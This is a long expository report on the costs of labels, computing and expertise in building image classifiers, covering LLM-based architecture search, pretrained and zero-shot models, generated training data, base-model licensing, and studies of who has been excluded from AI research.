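The 3.9-point lead over the expert design on CIFAR-100 overstates the advantage over human designers, because the expert network had 3.1 million parameters and the AgentNAS network had 26.0 million. Dong and Yang list an error of 17.18% for DenseNet-BC, a 25.6-million-parameter network designed by hand several years earlier, which cuts the lead to 1.7 points. When Jeong and colleagues limited the network's size, AgentNAS reached an error of 18.10% with 4.1 million parameters. GDAS had reached 18.13% with 2.5 million in 2019. These comparisons are rough because the papers used different training recipes,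 but they suggest a modest improvement on ordinary photographs.

On less familiar data, the architecture mattered much more. In one task, the network has to count the different categories among four small photographs in a grid. The language model's first network had an error of 69.64%. Tuning only the recipe for 160 trials reduced that to 57.23%, while changing the architecture as well reduced it to 11.20%. Architecture search also improved results far more than tuning the recipe alone on four of the other five tasks in this test.

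Most of the design came from the language model. Before any ordinary search, its best network beat the published results on 10 of the 17 tasks, and the search raised that to 11. When Jeong and colleagues repeated six tasks ten times each, the search phase produced a statistically significant improvement on only three. Random search in the same space did about as well as evolution, doing better on three of six tasks. This fits the earlier criticism, which still holds, that a well-built space matters more than the strategy for searching it.

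Repeated runs also weaken some of AgentNAS's headline results. Most of the 17 figures come from single runs, and the 38.71% error for photographs on a sphere was among the best of ten runs. The average was 45.21%, still better than the earlier 48.23%. On the language task, AgentNAS had an error of 0.49% in the main run, but its average of 2.10% was no better than einspace's 2.08%.

Weaker language models could design networks but sometimes failed to build a usable search space. The best first-phase network from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model that anyone can download, had an error of 2.44% on the language task. But some of the alternatives the model then wrote were defective, and the error rose to 52.88% after the search. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly failed to produce a valid search space for one physics task. Models stronger than any tested were available by late 2026, so this limit may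 already matter less.

All 17 tasks were small or medium-sized. On ImageNet-1k, 320 trials at 30% of the usual length, plus 16 full runs, would take about as much computing as 112 full training runs of ResNet-50. At $20 to $30 a run, that would cost roughly $2,200 to $3,400. Nobody has shown that the method works at that scale.

### Other language models as designers

Other researchers have tried to make this kind of design need less computing. In *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, Gu, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) used one language model to write convolutional networks and another to diagnose their problems. After each attempt, the system recorded the problem, the suggested change and the outcome, even when the code crashed. It completed 2,000 attempts in about 18 hours on a single RTX 4090 gaming card. That is about 32 seconds per attempt, including writing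 the code, so the accuracy estimates must come from very short training runs.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Neural Network Generation* (2025) tested different numbers of example networks in the prompt used to request a design from an LLM. The experiments covered 1,900 generated networks on seven benchmarks. The study concluded that the number of examples needs to be chosen carefully, and that a quick check for duplicates can avoid training the same network twice.

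Researchers disagree about how much of the work the language model should do. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) treats it as a designer of new architectures, while *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) argues for a narrower role. *CoLLM-NAS* (2025) uses several models together to guide a search. Jeong and colleagues list CIFAR-100 accuracies of 74.17% to 82.81% for three earlier systems and 84.50% for AgentNAS, but the systems differed in their language models, training and number of trials.

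### The expertise that remains

By 2018, programs could choose the operations inside a network plan made by hand, though choosing at random worked nearly as well. By 2026, language models could also write the plan, the options to choose from and the training recipe, which is most of an architecture designer's work on a small task. People still decide what the network is for and how to judge it.

One such decision is what to tell the program. Jeong and colleagues followed the benchmark's rules and hid the subject of seven tasks from the language model, then later revealed it for four. When they told the model that one task involved multiplying three handwritten digits and keeping the last digit of the result, the error fell from 3.53% to 1.03%. When they told it that another task was predicting the results of chess games, the error rose from 31.39% to 35.34%. According to the logs, the model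 had relied on prior knowledge of chess and skipped the tests it would otherwise have run on the data.

Someone also has to check that the validation images represent the real job. In the language task, the model's first network had a test error of 0.32%, lower than that of any network the main run produced afterwards. The search moved away from it because other networks scored better on the validation data, so a builder who trusted the validation score would not have noticed that the test error had risen.

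People also have to set the limits on size and speed. Without a limit, AgentNAS produced a network of 54.7 million parameters for the satellite task, where the expert design had 0.48 million. With a limit of 3.4 million, it produced a smaller network that was also more accurate, with an error of 9.35% instead of 10.85%.

Some design knowledge is now built into the search software. Jeong and colleagues found that the language model sometimes cut a network into pieces too small to search well, so they added a step that first groups related layers into modules. On CIFAR-100, the search without this step ended at 18.15% error, worse than its starting point of 16.74%. With the step, it reached 15.50%. AgentNAS users benefit from this fix without understanding it, much as someone who downloads ResNet benefits from skip connections.

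## How far do pretrained models remove these requirements?

Anyone who downloads ResNet's architecture can usually download trained weights too. Starting from those weights removes nearly all the computing and most of the design work from a typical project. It can also cut the number of labelled training images needed to a tenth or less, at least for ordinary photographs. The reduction is often smaller for specialist images. Every project still needs someone to label images for testing.

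### Keeping the filters and replacing the last layer

The edge and colour detectors in the early layers of a network trained on ImageNet are useful for almost any picture. Only the final layer is tied to ImageNet's list of categories. Someone with a different list can replace that layer and keep everything else.

The way to do this that takes the least computing is a linear probe, which freezes the old weights and trains only the new layer. Just before its final layer, ResNet-50 reduces each image to 2,048 numbers, called features. For five categories, the new layer has 2,048 × 5 weights and five biases, or 10,245 parameters, while the frozen part has about 23.5 million. Because the frozen weights don't change, the builder can run each image through the network once, save the features and fit the new layer to them. At a quarter of an A100's peak speed, running 1,000 images through the network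 takes about a tenth of a second, plus the time to load them.

Fine-tuning also starts from the downloaded weights but adjusts all of them by gradient descent, usually with a low learning rate so that useful filters survive. It needs more computing than a probe because every step runs backpropagation through the whole network. Other methods fall between the two. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues, 2025) describes adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen network, which often do better than full fine-tuning.

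Later layers are less general than early ones. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) cites an experiment in which Yosinski and colleagues transferred AlexNet between ImageNet's natural and man-made categories. Freezing the first layer did not reduce accuracy, but freezing later layers reduced it substantially.

### Accuracy with few labels

Kornblith, Shlens and Le compared probes, fine-tuning and training from scratch, using 16 convolutional networks on 12 datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, and beat the probe in 179. On average, fine-tuning came close to the best result in 26 epochs, while training from scratch took 444. With only 47 to 800 labelled images in total, the probe did as well as fine-tuning or better, probably because it has so few weights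 to overfit.

Each fine-tuning run took 20,000 steps with 256 images per step, or about 5.1 million images counting repeats. For ResNet-50, that is less than a twentieth of a standard ImageNet run and would cost about a dollar at late 2026 prices.

Larger base models need even fewer labels. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) pretrained a very wide ResNet with 928 million parameters on JFT-300M, Google's private image collection, and fine-tuned it on parts of ImageNet-1k.

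| Labelled images per category | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72.0% |
| 10 | 76.8% |
| 100 | 84.1% |
| About 1,280 (all) | 87.5% |

Brigato and colleagues' tuned ResNet-50, trained from scratch, reached only 45.0% accuracy with 50 images per category. If it followed the Baidu learning curve, it would need about 440 per category to reach 72%, nearly 90 times as many as the pretrained network. This comparison overstates the benefit of pretraining, because the pretrained network was far larger and JFT-300M's categories probably included many of ImageNet's, although the researchers had removed ImageNet's test images.

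A harder test used 19 varied tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, including counting objects and classifying medical and satellite images. The average accuracy was 76.3%. Kolesnikov and colleagues used a fixed rule to set the length of training, the image size and whether to blend pairs of training images, rather than searching for the best settings for each task. They kept all other settings the same. A beginner could follow this rule, though heavier tuning improved the results further.

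The builder still has to pick a base model, and its ImageNet score isn't always a good guide. Kornblith and colleagues found that some common training settings, including dropout, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point but made linear probes much less accurate. The loss was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of their 16 networks. These settings affected fine-tuning much less. Ramtoula and colleagues found that the best base model also differs between tasks, and that its most useful features sometimes come from a middle layer. Trying several models with probes takes little computing, so this choice requires much less skill than designing an architecture.

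### When training from scratch catches up

Pretraining matters less as the number of labelled images grows. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compares object detectors trained on COCO from random weights with detectors trained on COCO from ImageNet weights. The table shows their average precision on the test images.

| COCO training images | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
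|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

On the full dataset, the network scored 36.8 starting from random weights and 40.3 starting from pretrained ones after the usual fine-tuning schedule. When trained from scratch, it needed about three times as many steps to catch up, and earlier comparisons had often stopped too soon to show that it could.

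The threshold of about 10,000 images doesn't apply to classification. Each COCO picture has labels and locations for about seven objects, so 10,000 pictures contain some 70,000 labelled examples. On another detection benchmark, with 15,000 training images but only 2.3 objects in each, the network trained from scratch stayed five points behind the pretrained one.

For classification, how much pretraining helps depends on how well its categories match the new ones. On 196 car models, Kornblith and colleagues' best network reached 92.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 93.3% when pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. ImageNet has more pictures of cars than the car dataset, but it sorts them into only ten broad types. A network can learn to separate those types without learning the details that distinguish one model year from the next. On 100 kinds of aircraft, training from scratch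 matched fine-tuning with only 16 images per category.

Medical images differ even more from ImageNet. In *Transfusion* (2019), Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy in about 200,000 retinal photographs. They measured the AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 96.4% when trained from scratch and 96.7% with pretraining, while a network with only 1.1 million parameters reached 95.8% either way.

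With 5,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. But a simpler network with a third as many parameters scored 93.6% without pretraining, so more than half of the gain only made up for a network that was too large for the data. Raghu and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks reused pretrained features mainly in their lowest two layers. Random weights, rescaled to match the sizes of the pretrained ones, gave much of pretraining's speed-up in training without any learned features.

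*Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) describes a second study that also traced the benefit mainly to low-level image statistics. These results limit what a builder should expect from ImageNet weights on scans, but they don't contradict the gains on small datasets. Pretrained weights mostly save time for someone with 200,000 graded photographs, while someone with a few hundred may not get a usable network without them.

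### Pretraining without labels

The base models described so far learned from labelled images. Self-supervised learning replaces the labels with a task that a program can create from the pictures alone. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's version, which trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, on different crops of the same picture. Training adjusts the student so that its description of a small crop matches the teacher's description of a larger one. Training also hides some patches of the picture from the student and adjusts it to match the teacher's features for those patches. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and extra terms in the loss stop the two networks from giving every picture the same description.

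The main DINOv3 model, a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, along with some existing research datasets. A linear probe on the frozen model scored 88.4% on ImageNet-1k. The best model pretrained on labels had scored 89.5% under a slightly different test procedure. On a benchmark of plant and animal species, DINOv3 scored 89.8%, higher than every other model in the comparison.

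Pretraining without labels still depended on human choices. Siméoni and colleagues started with 17 billion images, used software to select a balanced set, and added pictures resembling those in chosen benchmark datasets. ImageNet-1k supplied a tenth of the training batches. In shorter trial runs, accuracy on the species benchmark was 70.1% with unselected images and 87.0% with the final mixture. The linear probes also needed labels, and the 88.4% result used all 1.28 million of ImageNet's.

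Few builders could run the full model on a camera or a laptop, so Meta also trained smaller networks, including four ConvNeXts, to reproduce its features, a process called distillation. The smallest ConvNeXt needs about 1/700 of the full model's arithmetic per image. The table compares the largest ConvNeXt, which has 198 million parameters, with the same architecture trained on ImageNet's larger labelled collection.

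| Test images | Trained on labels | Distilled from DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, with corrected labels | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 58.4% | 81.3% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The distilled network was slightly worse on pictures like those in ImageNet but much better on unfamiliar ones. A small convolutional network can therefore benefit from pretraining that its user could not afford. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) trains only a linear probe on a frozen DINOv3 ConvNeXt to detect fake images on small devices. The smallest version produces 768 features, so a yes-or-no probe has only 769 parameters. *UltraBench 2* (2026) includes two of the ConvNeXts among the base models it tests on ultrasound.

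### Classifying from a category's name

Image–text models can classify pictures without any labelled examples of the new categories, which is known as zero-shot classification. OpenAI's CLIP, the best-known early one, has an image network and a text network, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Training on captioned pictures from the web makes the two lists similar when picture and caption belong together. To use CLIP as a classifier, the builder writes a short phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a sparrow", and the program picks the phrase whose numbers best match the picture's.

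In Siméoni and colleagues' comparison of models of similar size, CLIP reached 76.6% on ImageNet-1k this way, and Google's SigLIP 2 reached 83.1%. Both beat AlexNet by a wide margin, although they learned from captions rather than ImageNet's labels. SigLIP 2's training used more than 40 billion pairs of images and text.

Zero-shot accuracy is much less reliable for fine distinctions. *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation* (2026) reports results for the original SigLIP before and after fine-tuning on labelled images.

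| Task | Names only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Car models | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Dog breeds | 76.2% | 86.1% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| North American birds (NABirds) | 50.8% | 77.3% |
| Aircraft models | 21.3% | 87.4% |

Given only the names of the 200 bird species in CUB, the pretrained model did as well as Brigato and colleagues' tuned network, which reached 70.8% after training from scratch on 30 labelled photographs per species. Names were nearly useless for aircraft, probably because web captions seldom give an airliner's exact variant, though they often give a car's make and model. The model could still learn to tell the aircraft apart when it was fine-tuned. A builder needs labelled images to check whether names alone are enough.

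### General models against small trained networks

A builder can also ask a vision-language model which category a picture belongs to. *Cost-Aware Vision–Language Model Arbitration for Fabric Structure Recognition* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with small convolutional networks on 14 types of woven and knitted fabric. The collection had 5,719 studio photographs, 200 to 417 of each type, with 1,550 kept for testing.

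| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP, from names and descriptions | 6.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion parameters | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, choosing among three suggested types | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, 29 million parameters | 90.5% |
| The same network in two stages, broad group first | 93.9% |

Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so CLIP learned nothing useful about fabric from its captions. The ConvNeXt also started from pretrained weights, but it did better because it was then trained on a few hundred labelled pictures of each fabric.

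The accuracy figures are a poor guide to the best general models of late 2026, which are much stronger than these small open ones. A commercial cloud model scored 73.3% on the four hardest fabrics, close to the single-stage ConvNeXt's 76.9%, though the two were tested on different samples. Wang and colleagues were also promoting their own system, which passes doubtful images to a cloud model. They could cut that share from 60% of images to under 10% without a measurable loss of accuracy, so the cloud model added very little.

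The differences in speed and price are likely to last longer. The ConvNeXt took about 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, so it could classify a million images in about five and a half hours. A decision that involved the cloud model took 1.3 seconds. A general model would cost roughly $360 to $5,150 per million images at the prices Monk found for describing museum pictures. Someone with 500 images a month would pay under $3 a month and, if the general model were accurate enough, would not need to train anything.

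Pretrained models make some mistakes because they don't know how the builder defined the labels. In *When Does Multimodal AI Help?* (2026), a trained convolutional network beat a vision-language model at classifying images of radio spectrum use. On one task, the vision-language model kept rating severity as "moderate" where the correct label was usually "low", because the researchers had defined the levels with a numerical cut-off that can't be seen in the images. The vision-language model did better at writing an analysis, which a convolutional network can't do.

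### Generated training images

Pretrained image generators can also be used to make extra training images for a network that starts from random weights. Xiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets*, trained ResNet-50 on nine small datasets and added five generated images for every real one. The averages below cover six datasets of ordinary photographs and three of medical images.

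| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.9% | 68.2% |
| Best ordinary augmentation | 62.8% | 79.4% |
| Plain Stable Diffusion images added | 55.3% | 67.2% |
| Images from the researchers' method added | 81.8% | 85.8% |

Plain generated images helped less than good ordinary augmentation, and on abdominal scans they cut accuracy from 76.3% to 51.6%. Stable Diffusion was trained mostly on web images, so it could easily produce a scan that looked plausible but didn't match its label. The paper's method avoids this by keeping the labelled object from a real photograph and generating only a new background. It also makes milder changes to images that are still hard for the classifier.

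The gains look larger than they are because the starting point was weak. Trained only on real images, ResNet-50 scored 19.8% on car models, whereas Kornblith and colleagues had reached 92.7% on a car benchmark by carefully tuning a different network and training it from scratch for a long time. Even with generated images, Xiang and colleagues scored 89.7% on cat and dog breeds, below the 96.6% that Big Transfer's fine-tuned network had reached.

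This method also relies on pretrained models. It used Stable Diffusion to make the images, another model to find the objects in most datasets, and GPT-5.5 to suggest backgrounds. Fine-tuning a downloaded network is simpler and usually the better first choice. Generated images may still be useful when the final network has an unusual design with no pretrained weights available.

### Where labelled images are still needed

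A model pretrained on Instagram images works well for some satellite tasks, but pretraining on satellite images helps with others. On six satellite classification tasks, the frozen DINOv3 web model averaged 81.6% using only red, green and blue. The best specialised model averaged 79.9%, with fine-tuning and every available band of light. Siméoni and colleagues also pretrained a version on 493 million satellite images. It was better at estimating the height of trees, with an average error of 2.02 metres instead of 2.17, and at identifying the causes of deforestation. To add infrared as a fourth input, they set its starting weights to the average of the three colour weights, but the network still needed examples to learn what infrared adds.

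Microscopy laboratories often have many images but few labels, so self-supervised learning suits them. Siméoni and colleagues cite several groups that pretrained models on microscope images of tissue. A laboratory whose stain or instrument is not represented in the pretraining data may have to collect its own images and fine-tune again.

Factories have many pictures of good products but few of defects. Industrial inspection systems often store a pretrained network's features for normal products and flag anything that differs too much from all of them. Training then needs no examples of defects, but someone still has to measure how many defects the system misses. If one part in 1,000 is faulty, finding 100 faulty parts for a test means checking about 100,000 parts.

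Rare diseases cause the same difficulty. If a network detected 90% of the 54 severe cases in Gulshan and colleagues' routine test images, the standard error on that figure would be about four percentage points, however good its pretraining was.

Testing has therefore become the largest labelling job in many projects. For a classifier with accuracy p, measured on N randomly chosen images, the standard error is

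√(p(1 − p) / N)

Measuring the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes 900 labelled test images. Training a linear probe might take only 50, and a zero-shot model needs none for training. At the rates assumed earlier, having three specialists grade all 900 test images costs $4,500, while fine-tuning the network might cost a dollar.

### Has the cost only moved?

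He, Girshick and Dollár objected that pretraining is "not free", because someone had to collect and label ImageNet, work that comparisons usually ignore. The same objection applies more strongly to newer base models. Siméoni and colleagues list the GPU time for one full training run of each of three such models. The prices below use hourly rates from autumn 2026 of $1.94 for an A100 and $2.74 for an H100.

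| Base model | GPU time for one run | Approximate rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 22,016 A100 hours | $43,000 |
| DINOv3 | 61,440 H100 hours | $168,000 |
| MetaCLIP, an image–text model | 368,640 A100 hours | $715,000 |

One DINOv3 run costs several thousand times as much as training ResNet-50 on ImageNet. That run used less than 1% of the project's total computing, which Siméoni and colleagues estimate at roughly nine million GPU hours. If all of those were H100 hours, renting them would cost about $25 million. A competitor would also need a comparable collection of images, and very few organisations have access to 17 billion.

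However, moving the cost also reduced it per user, because any number of people can copy the finished weights. If 1,000 builders use DINOv3, its final training run works out at $168 each, and another user adds nothing to the total cost of that run. The objection is stronger when it comes to control, because the company that trains a base model chooses the images, decides which versions to release and sets the terms of use. Google, for example, planned to release the Big Transfer network trained on ImageNet's public collection of 14 million images, but not the more accurate one trained on JFT-300M.

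Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) is royalty-free, and companies can use the model in their products, according to The Decoder's *Meta makes its state-of-the-art DINOv3 image analysis model available for commercial projects*. Developers own the changes they make, but anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under Meta's terms and display the words "Built with DINOv3".

Other terms leave the builder dependent on Meta. The licence bars uses prohibited by trade controls, including those related to military purposes, espionage and "nuclear industries or applications", so someone using the model to inspect welds at a nuclear power station might need legal advice first. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Meta can also change the terms with immediate effect, as long as the new version is "similar in spirit".

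A builder who can't accept such terms has weaker but still useful alternatives. In Kolesnikov and colleagues' tests, the network pretrained on JFT-300M averaged 76.3% on the 19 varied tasks. The same architecture averaged 70.6% when pretrained on the public collection of 14 million images, and 66.9% when pretrained on ImageNet-1k alone. Pretraining a network that large is expensive even on ImageNet-1k, but a small laboratory could afford to pretrain an ordinary ResNet-50 on that dataset.

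## Who has been kept from building image classifiers?

If the costs of labels, computing and expertise keep people out, some groups should be missing among the people who build image classifiers. Researchers have looked for such gaps mainly in conference papers and lists of prominent AI models, which cover frontier research. Evidence about people who train a classifier for their own use comes mostly from individual projects, many of them by doctors.

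### Conference papers after 2012

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied how AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest changed who published at AI conferences. They treated the win as a shock because few had expected networks trained on graphics processors to do so well. They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten covered AI, including three on computer vision, and the other 47 covered fields such as software engineering and mobile computing.

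Comparing the years before and after 2012 would mix the effect of deep learning with everything else that was changing in computing research. Ahmed and Wahed therefore used a synthetic control, which predicts what would have happened without deep learning. For example, large firms' papers at a vision conference might have risen and fallen before 2012 in line with a weighted average of their papers at a database conference and a graphics conference. The same weighted average after 2012 would then give a reasonable guess at how the vision conference would have developed without deep learning.

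Their version of the method predicts the number of papers from a group at conference i in year t as

papers(i, t) = a(i) + h(t) + b · size(i, t) + Σ λ(i, k) · f(k, t)

Here a is the conference's usual level, h is a change common to all conferences that year, and b adjusts for the conference's total number of papers. Each f is a hidden trend, and λ is how strongly it affects conference i. The program estimates the trends from the 47 other conferences and each AI conference's λ from the years before 2012. The effect is the actual number of papers minus the predicted number, averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012 onward.

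Ahmed and Wahed counted a paper for every group with at least one author on it. As a check, they also divided the credit for each paper among its authors. The table shows papers per conference per year, with universities grouped by QS world ranking.

| Group | Average, all 57 conferences | Difference from prediction | Difference with shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23.2 | +44.5 | +22.1 |
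| Universities ranked 1–50 | 66.9 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Ranked 51–100 | 35.4 | +4.2 (could be chance) | −6.1 |
| Ranked 101–200 | 32.1 | −0.1 (could be chance) | −6.2 |
| Ranked 201–300 | 20.0 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Ranked 301–500 | 22.2 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

The first two groups' gains overlap because about 21 of the additional papers were joint work between large technology firms and top-50 universities. A negative number means a group published fewer papers than predicted, but its output may not have fallen, since AI conferences were growing quickly.

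The firms' gain was small until 2014 but reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Most of it came from working with universities. Across firms of all sizes, papers written with a university rose by 41 a year per conference, while papers by firms alone rose by 8. Collaborations with top-50 universities rose by 26, compared with 4 for all the universities ranked 301–500. A researcher at a lower-ranked university was therefore much less likely to get to use a firm's machines and data through a joint project.

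Two further checks support the link to 2012. Ahmed and Wahed found no comparable jump in large technology firms' papers when they applied the method to software engineering conferences, or when they pretended that the shock had come in 2009. The results were broadly similar with another university ranking or one from before the shock. The size of the effect is less certain, because the prediction assumes a straight-line relationship between a conference's size and a group's papers, but the average conference had 189 papers a year and the largest had 1,648. Firms may also have moved researchers from other fields into AI, which would lower the prediction and exaggerate their gain.

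### Was computing the cause?

Ahmed and Wahed call the gap a "compute divide", but the synthetic control can't separate the effect of computing from the effects of other changes after 2012. Firms also had private datasets and were hiring the people who knew how to use them. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 faculty members who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018. When a professor moves to Google, their new papers count towards the firm's output instead of the university's, even if the university has plenty of graphics processors.

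Their own results hint that money for computing wasn't enough. Large companies outside the technology industry could presumably have bought graphics processors too, yet they published no more AI papers than predicted. They may have lacked the expertise or had no interest in publishing.

To test the role of computing, Ahmed and Wahed used OpenAI's yearly estimates of the computation used to train the best-known AI models. In years when the estimates were higher, firms published more at AI conferences, top-50 universities published slightly more, and universities ranked below 100 published less. But there is only one estimate per year, the same for every institution, and the estimates rose steeply after 2012. Anything else that grew over the same years, such as salaries for AI researchers, could produce the same pattern.

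They also found that, in abstracts at one large AI conference, firms and top-50 universities mentioned graphics processors more often than universities ranked 301–500, which wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. A shortage of computing power could explain this, but so could a lack of people trained in deep learning.

Some of the inequality was older than deep learning. Historically Black colleges and universities in the United States produced 260 papers at the ten AI conferences in 20 years, 157 of them from one university, while Microsoft produced 3,302. Ahmed and Wahed found no clear change in these colleges' output after 2012, so the rising cost of research can't be the main reason for their low output.

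Papers are also a poor measure of who builds classifiers. The ten conferences cover language, data mining and other fields as well as vision, and they accept work that advances the field, so a hospital that trains a network to sort its own scans would not normally appear there. The study is good evidence that frontier research became more concentrated after 2012, but it can't show how much of this was due to labels, computing or skill.

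### Who trains the largest models

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took a database of 650 notable models and selected those in the top quarter for training computation among models of their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams working entirely in industry produced about 81%.

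The researchers also compared the hardware reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with an industry author used hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as other teams. About 30% of the industry teams had more powerful hardware than the best-equipped academics, though some had hardware no more powerful than a typical university group's.

These measurements show a gap in the computing that researchers use, but not its cause. Besiroglu and colleagues list several probable reasons besides money. Large clusters need specialist engineers, whom few universities employ, and many leading industry laboratories belong to companies that rent out computers. Academics may also prefer questions that need less computation. Across the 25 largest machine learning topics, a 10% rise in computing-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in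 the share of papers from purely academic teams. The fall was larger in language research, at 2.4%, so language models probably account for much of the average fall.

The gap persisted in 2025, when industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models released (91.6%), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Five came from collaborations between industry and academia, two from other organisations and one from academia alone. The United States produced 50 of the 95, China 30 and South Korea 5.

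The figures come from a list compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, which includes models that set a record on a benchmark, have over 1,000 citations or have a million monthly users. The last criterion favours companies with widely used products. Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified only through wide use and still found a steep academic decline, so the criterion can't explain the whole decline. Both counts combine image models with language models and others, and neither measures who can train an ordinary classifier.

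Concentration at the frontier could still affect ordinary builders, because they rely on published code and training recipes. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 81% of purely academic teams had released their code. They estimated that purely industrial teams were about 32 percentage points less likely to release theirs. According to Stanford HAI, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code.

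### Public computing programmes

Governments have responded by offering researchers shared computers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation leads a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which combines computing, data, software and training from public agencies and companies. One of its aims is to increase the diversity of people working in AI.

Gil and Jha (2024) report on a workshop that the foundation supported to help plan the programme, in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*. The participants were AI researchers and specialists in shared computing, who stand to benefit from more public spending. But several of the obstacles they described would remain even if the government bought more machines:

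- Many researchers don't know that national computers are available, and others are uncomfortable competing for time on them.
- Applicants have to describe their experiments and expected results in advance, which is difficult for exploratory work.
- Shared machines have queues, so researchers may not get access before a conference deadline.
- Small universities often have nobody to coach applicants or help them move their software.

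Most academic projects need only a small or medium amount of computing, so the effort of applying for it can outweigh the benefit. Many groups run their own machines instead, and graduate students spend research time repairing them and updating their software. For these groups, the barrier is partly a shortage of technical staff.

There is some evidence that public supercomputers can make large projects possible. In Besiroglu and colleagues' survey, the largest self-supervised model from an academically led team was a protein-analysis network trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but it used less than 1% as much computation as industry's largest model. Chinese research organisations produced a notable share of the large models from outside industry, which Besiroglu and colleagues link to generous government support.

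Ahmed and Wahed cite a more encouraging precedent in BITNET, an early computer network that made it cheaper for universities to work together. Researchers at mid-ranked universities gained more from it than those at elite ones. However, BITNET was useful to anyone with a connection, while a supercomputer is useful mainly to people who can successfully apply for access and run large jobs. To find out whether a computing programme widens participation, its organisers would need to track first-time users at smaller institutions and compare their later work with that of similar researchers who had no access.

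### Computer vision in Africa

African institutions are almost absent from the best-known venues for vision research. For *The State of Computer Vision Research in Africa*, Omotayo, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2024) collected about 45,000 papers published between 2012 and 2022 in leading vision and machine learning conferences and journals. They counted every author on every paper and found that African institutions accounted for 0.06% of the total, compared with 74% for North America and Asia together.

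This figure is based on where researchers worked, not on their nationality. The study's three lead authors worked at universities in the United States and Canada, so a paper by those three alone would not count as African. One of the problems they describe is the loss of trained people to other countries.

A wider search by Omotayo and colleagues found about 12,000 vision papers with at least one author at an African institution, after removing papers included by mistake. Institutions in northern and southern Africa produced 88.5% of them. The researchers also catalogued 129 image datasets, for which image classification was the most common task. The datasets include images of potholes in South African streets, crops in Kenyan fields and 14 Nigerian dishes. People in Africa do build image classifiers, but this work seldom appears in the venues that studies of inequality usually count.

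Omotayo and colleagues also asked African researchers what held them back, and received 115 responses. The three most common answers were lack of funding, poor access to resources such as computing, and a shortage of African datasets. Their pilot study, *Towards a Better Understanding of the Computer Vision Research Community in Africa* (2023), which put similar questions to 14 people in four countries, also identified a lack of in-depth knowledge of computer vision, compared with machine learning in general. In the larger survey, 54.5% of graduate students named better university courses as one of the two most urgent improvements, compared with 21.4% of industry professionals.

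The survey therefore covers labels, computing and skill, as well as the lack of money that can cause all three shortages. But it records opinions, which respondents chose from a list the researchers had drawn up. Half of the respondents came from eastern Africa. The researchers recruited through the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning community, so people who had never managed to enter the field were unlikely to see the questionnaire.

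### Doctors who can't code

Studies of doctors using code-free tools test more directly whether a lack of skill keeps people out. The user uploads labelled images to a website and chooses the type of task, and the service selects an architecture, sets the training options and trains the network.

In 2019 Livia Faes, a doctor at the Cantonal Hospital Lucerne in Switzerland, and colleagues reported an early test in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Two physicians with no deep learning experience studied the basics for 10 hours and then built their own classifiers, according to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*. *Automated Deep Learning in Healthcare* describes how they used Google's automated tool and five public datasets, which included chest X-rays, skin lesions and two types of eye scan. On the eye images, their networks did about as well as networks experts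 had built for the same data, according to Eye News. The classifiers generally worked well when choosing between two categories, but did worse on images from outside the original datasets.

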